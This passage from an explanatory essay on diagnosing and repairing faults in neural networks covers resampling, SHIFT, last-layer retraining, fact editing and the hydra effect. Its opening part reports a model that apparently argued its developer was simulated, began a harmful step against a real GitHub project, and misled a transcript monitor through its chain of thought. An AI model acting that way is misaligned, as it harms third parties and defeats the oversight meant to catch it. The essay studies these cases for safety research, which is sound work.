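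The second of these points is weaker than it seems. Because the developer was real, any argument that the developer was simulated had to contain an error, while a bad argument for the true conclusion is easier to overlook. The case for motivated reasoning would be much stronger if the test were repeated with a simulated developer and the invalid arguments still favoured whichever answer let the model continue.

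Another kind of replay keeps the transcript fixed and changes the model. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic found Mythos 5 began the harmful step in 83 per cent of replays from one point, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. All four had read the same text, so the difference must come from the models. The replays cannot show which part of Mythos 5 is responsible.

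### What each kind of method can show

Only methods that don't look inside the model can directly find which reward or training example produced a behaviour. An autoencoder might have found a goblin feature in GPT-5.4, but that would not have led OpenAI to the Nerdy reward. Resampling can also show which piece of text controls an action. In Opus 4.7, for example, it separated the effect of realism from that of permission.

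Neither method measures a coupling as defined at the start, because both change the network's training data or its input. Anthropic's researchers measured one when they switched the reward-model features on and off while the model wrote a recipe. Methods that look inside the model can also detect information that it has but does not express, though they are much less informative about how that information got there.

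The choice sometimes depends on access. OpenAI could compare rewards because it had trained the model. If the letter-sorting company had downloaded an open-weight model, it could patch activations but might never see most of the training data. If it could reach the model only over the internet, it would be limited to changing its prompts and watching the results.

Outside methods also become less reliable when they depend on the model's own words. Anthropic tested a monitor, a language model that checks finished transcripts for misconduct, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of actions, because the chain of thought led it to treat the targets as simulated. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. Judging the actions without the model's explanation is still an outside method. But Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood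 their incident without the chain of thought, so investigators can't simply discard it.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction over the year to December 2026. The team had mainly pursued a complete account of how networks work. It now concentrates on research that could help safety within 6 to 18 months, including tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring activations for problems that a model does not put into words. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind the year before.

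Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If this trend continues, both reading and resampling the chain of thought will become less useful, because researchers can read and edit only the reasoning that a model writes down.

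## Does a successful repair confirm the diagnosis?

Suppose the company blames one internal direction for the violin error and removes it. The model then classifies the letter as routine, and its classifications of all other letters stay the same. This result supports the diagnosis but may not confirm it. If the direction caused the error, removing it should end the error, and a broader effect on the model would probably have changed other classifications too.

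The strength of this argument depends on how likely the repair was to work anyway:

odds after = odds before × P(repair works | diagnosis right) / P(repair works | diagnosis wrong)

If a repair works 90 per cent of the time when the diagnosis is right and 5 per cent when it is wrong, success multiplies the odds that the diagnosis is right by 18. If the repair also works 60 per cent of the time when the diagnosis is wrong, success multiplies those odds by only 1.5. Experiments on repairs suggest that people often overestimate how frequently a repair works when the diagnosis is right and underestimate how frequently it works when the diagnosis is wrong.

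### Deleting features that people judged irrelevant

Some of the best evidence for the argument comes from a fault that researchers planted. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Their repair, called SHIFT, has four steps:

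1. Find the sparse autoencoder features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy. There were 67.
2. Read the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes, and decide whether it is relevant to the profession. The team judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.
3. Set those features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

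The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match the person's gender about half the time. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features deleted by judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
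| The same, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features deleted by measured effect on gender | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The further training is the most informative part because the classifier did not go back to using gender, even though gender still predicted every label in that data. The deleted features must therefore have carried most of the gender information that the classifier could easily use. The team chose those features without any labelled examples that separated gender from profession, although they knew which cue they had planted.

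The result is weaker evidence about individual features. Any two sets of 55 features drawn from the same 67 must share at least 43. Deleting the set chosen by judgement gave the same overall accuracy as deleting the set chosen by measurement, but the scores for the worst group differed, so the sets were not identical. The repair therefore supports the claim that the classifier relied on gender through this group of features, but not that each deleted feature was at fault. The comparison also doesn't include deleting 55 features at random, which would show how much any drastic pruning of the circuit helps.

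### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used a simpler repair to support a more specific diagnosis. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. Only 240 of its 4,795 training pictures show a bird against the wrong kind of background. They trained a network as usual, then replaced its last layer, which turns the final activations into class scores, with a new one trained on a small set in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. They did the same for three other tasks.

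| Task | Misleading cue | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | Background | 74.9 → 92.9% | 98.1 → 94.2% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 46.9 → 88.3% | 95.3 → 91.3% |
| Contradiction between sentences | Words such as "no" | 65.9 → 74.7% | 82.8 → 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | Mention of a social group | 55.6 → 70.1% | 92.1 → 87.2% |

The earlier layers did not change, so they must already have carried the information the new layer used. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

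Retraining alone does not establish this, because a new last layer is a kind of probe, and probes can read information that the network does not use. Testing the unrepaired network is more convincing. When the team tested it on images of the birds against plain grey, its accuracy for the worst group rose from 73.8 to 93.7 per cent. For a network whose training pictures contained no exceptions, it rose from 38.4 to 94 per cent. The old last layer could evidently use the bird when the background gave no competing cue.

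These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which probably taught them a good deal about birds. The team also trained networks from scratch on the joined images of digits and photographs described earlier. With a new last layer, these networks could classify the photographs well when the digit predicted the label 99 per cent of the time, but not when it always did.

The repair also lowered average accuracy on all four tasks. Some loss is unavoidable because these averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut helps.

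Other faults arise before the last layer, where networks sometimes discard important attributes, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They improved accuracy for the worst group on several benchmarks by retraining a classifier on features from all the layers. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that retraining the last layer had limited effect when they tried to correct the preference for texture over shape. Retraining it on images without their usual textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent, whereas a network trained on such images from the start reached 81.4 per cent.

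### Editing a fact where it is not stored

If a repair works at one layer, it is natural to conclude that the fault was there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on facts such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They first located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the name in the prompt, restores the original activations around one layer, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns:

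effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

In one example, the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a layer raised it to 0.462, that layer's effect would be 0.5.

The team traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. They then tried to replace each fact with a false one by editing the feed-forward weights at nine layers, one layer at a time. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, edits should succeed more at layers with large tracing effects. But layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent. At the editing method's usual layer, the correlation between tracing effect and success was slightly negative (−0.13).

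There was little variation to explain, since the edits achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible change at every layer except the last. This is a problem for diagnosis, because an edit can work almost anywhere. Other editing methods gave similar results, as did attempts to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Across all of these, the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation.

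Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that other layers supply. They conclude that causal tracing is a way to find where the model carries a fact rather than where to change it, not that the method is wrong. A successful edit at layer 6 is therefore weak evidence that the fault was in layer 6, unless the same edit fails at other layers. The same caution applies to repairs outside the network, since removing the reward behind OpenAI's goblins, for instance, could work regardless of which internal change had spread the habit.

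### When the network makes up for a removal

A correct diagnosis can also lead to a repair that fails. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how the later layers' contributions to the model's preferred answer changed.

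When a middle attention layer was removed, the later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Part of this came from another attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer but lowered it less after the removal. The model did this even though it was trained without dropout, a method that disables parts of a network at random during training and that had earlier been suggested as the reason networks learn such backups.

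Suppose a component adds 1.0 to the violin letter's "urgent" score, and "urgent" leads "routine" by 0.5. Removing the component should correct the error. But if later layers restore 70 per cent of the loss, the lead shrinks by only 0.3 and the model still classifies the letter as urgent, so the investigator wrongly concludes that the component didn't cause the error. Holding the later layers at their original values during the removal avoids this mistake, because it measures only the component's direct contribution.

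Layers also counteract each other in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found this in five of the seven families of language models they examined, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. On average, the outputs of neighbouring layers had a cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two outputs are equally large, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When the team changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. In the models that showed this pattern, removing a layer's output also changes the correction that follows, so the result never reflects the removed part alone.

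### Two routes to the same error

An invented model shows how these problems can mislead an investigator. Two routes, A and B, each carry a signal of 1 when a letter mentions a violin and 0 otherwise. The score for "urgent" is

z = e + 3 × max(A, B)

where e is the evidence from the rest of the letter. The model converts z into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and marks the letter urgent if this exceeds 0.8. The original violin letter has e = −1. A second routine letter that mentions a violin has e = 0.5, and a letter that is really urgent and mentions no violin has e = 2.5.

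| Change to the model | Original violin letter | Second violin letter | Really urgent letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88, urgent | 0.97, urgent | 0.92, urgent |
| Remove A | 0.88, urgent | 0.97, urgent | 0.92, urgent |
| Remove B | 0.88, urgent | 0.97, urgent | 0.92, urgent |
| Remove both | 0.27, routine | 0.62, routine | 0.92, urgent |
| Halve every score | 0.73, routine | 0.85, urgent | 0.78, routine |

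An investigator who removes one route at a time will conclude that neither causes the error, although the two together do. Halving every score corrects the original letter but leaves both routes working. Someone who tested only that letter could not distinguish this from a real repair. The other two letters show the difference, because the model still gets the second violin letter wrong and now misses an urgent one. If the test had included only very urgent letters, with e = 4 for example, nobody would have noticed the new error.

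### Repairs that need no diagnosis

Some methods remove shortcuts that nobody has identified. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) gives the example of a user who downloads a horse classifier that relies on a copyright tag. The user has only photographs without the tag to test it on. The classifier does well on them and its heat maps highlight the horses, so the user approves it.

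Their method weakens whatever those photographs do not exercise. It multiplies the activation aᵢ of each neuron by

cᵢ = E[aᵢ²] / (E[aᵢ²] + λ)

where E is the average over the user's photographs and λ sets the strength of the pruning. Take λ = 0.1. A neuron that detects horses and has an average squared activation of 4 keeps 98 per cent of its strength. One that detects the tag and averages 0.01 on these photographs keeps only 9 per cent. One neuron may serve both purposes, so a second version of the method prunes the directions along which activations vary least instead of single neurons.

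Linhardt and colleagues report that the pruned models relied much less on hidden shortcuts and were more accurate on new data. This helps the classifier's user but weakens the argument from repair to diagnosis. If an investigator blames a photographer's watermark, prunes the network broadly, and finds that the errors stop, the real cause could still be the colour of the fence, because the pruning would have worked just as well in that case.

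### How well repairs hold up

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five repair methods on image classifiers when data were scarce. Eight of their nine tests used 1,000 images each, with 8 training images and 2 validation images for each combination that broke the misleading pattern. The ninth used about 1,500 microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which size was a misleading sign of maturity. The table gives accuracy, averaged over the four groups, for four of the tests.

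| Test | No repair | Last layer retrained | Direction removed | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | 51.1% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces with a watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 65.9% | 79.6% |
| Cancer in tissue from two hospitals | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 75.4% |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 76.6% | 83.9% |

The method in the last column alters images until the network changes its answer. A teacher then checks whether the correct answer has also changed. If it has not, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. This method did best in six of the nine tests, but it did not help with the tissue images in the table.

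A failed repair may reflect too little data rather than a wrong diagnosis. Retraining the last layer barely helped with the squares, even though Delzer and Bender had planted the shortcut themselves and so knew the diagnosis was correct. They had to reuse training images that the network already classified perfectly, which left almost no error to learn from. Kirichenko and colleagues had recommended fresh images for this reason. With 93 images per group instead of 8, the method worked much better on the follicles.

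The "direction removed" method blocks a chosen direction during further training. It replaces the activations a with

a′ = a − v (v · (a − z))

where v is a direction of length 1 that represents the misleading cue, and z is the average activation on images without the cue. Every image then has the same value along v. Only the later layers continue to train, because the earlier ones might otherwise learn to represent the cue along a different direction. With correct labels for the cue, this improved average accuracy in all nine tests.

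It was much harder to tell where the block belonged. In one test with blond hair, a block at layer 1 worked best on the validation images, while a block at layer 6 worked best on the much larger test set. Chance can easily produce such a result when there are so few validation images. If four of them break the misleading pattern, and a worthless repair gets each one right half the time, it has a 72 per cent chance of getting all four right in at least one of 20 independent settings.

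Four of the five methods also require labels showing which images contain the cue, so someone must have a diagnosis before using them. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels from SpRAy, which groups heat maps, but obtained usable ones in only five of the nine tests. In one of those five, just 20 per cent of the images that SpRAy assigned to a rare group belonged there. SpRAy also grouped some tissue images by a black bar across the picture, and some portraits by background colour instead of gender. The method with altered images doesn't require group labels, but it does require a teacher that already gives the right answers, which in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data.

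### What makes a repair good evidence

A repair is better evidence if it removes the suspected dependence and leaves correct behaviour alone. On the images of squares, blocking the direction for background brightness corrected many of the errors without lowering accuracy or confidence elsewhere. Training hardest on whichever group the network got wrong most often also corrected many errors, but it made the network less confident and sometimes less accurate on the other images. The first result is therefore better evidence about the blocked direction. The steering that corrected most of the web agent's invented buttons is weaker evidence because it also disrupted valid actions.

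A single corrected answer is weak evidence of specificity. The investigator should also remeasure the coupling after the repair. In the invented model, changing "violin" to "guitar" lowers the original letter's score by 3. After the repair halves this effect, the same change still lowers the score by 1.5, so the dependence remains.

The repair should also work on new cases with the same suspected cause. *Where do Models go Wrong?* (Levin, Shu and colleagues, 2022) ranked an image classifier's filters for each misclassified image by how sensitive the error was to their weights, compared with other images. Images with similar rankings tended to involve the same confusion. Beagles mistaken for basset hounds, for example, were photographed from above or with their legs out of view, which hides the main difference between the breeds. When the researchers adjusted a few of the top-ranked filters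 to correct one image, some of the similar images were also classified correctly, which would be unlikely if the adjustment had only memorised the first image.

Levin and colleagues also tested their repair against switching off random filters. Switching off the 100 highest-ranked filters lowered the network's confidence in its wrong answer by up to 30 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for 100 random filters. The repair corrected the most errors, 12 per cent, when around 30 of the highest-ranked filters were switched off, and random filters corrected fewer. The ranking was therefore informative about the errors, although most of them remained.

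A fairer comparison would match the amount of disturbance as well as the number of filters. The error is by definition sensitive to the top-ranked filters, so switching them off will usually change the output more than switching off random ones. For the violin letter, the company could remove the blamed direction and, separately, each of 99 other directions whose removal changes the scores of ordinary letters by about as much. If two of those 99 removals corrected as many new violin letters as removing the blamed direction did, the p-value would be (1 + 2) / (99 + 1), or 0.03.

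Even a result like that would not show whether the insurer's letters or an accidental overlap of directions caused the error, because removing the violin's influence on "urgent" should correct it in both cases. The company would have to try a repair that should work in only one of those cases, such as retraining the model without the insurer's letters.
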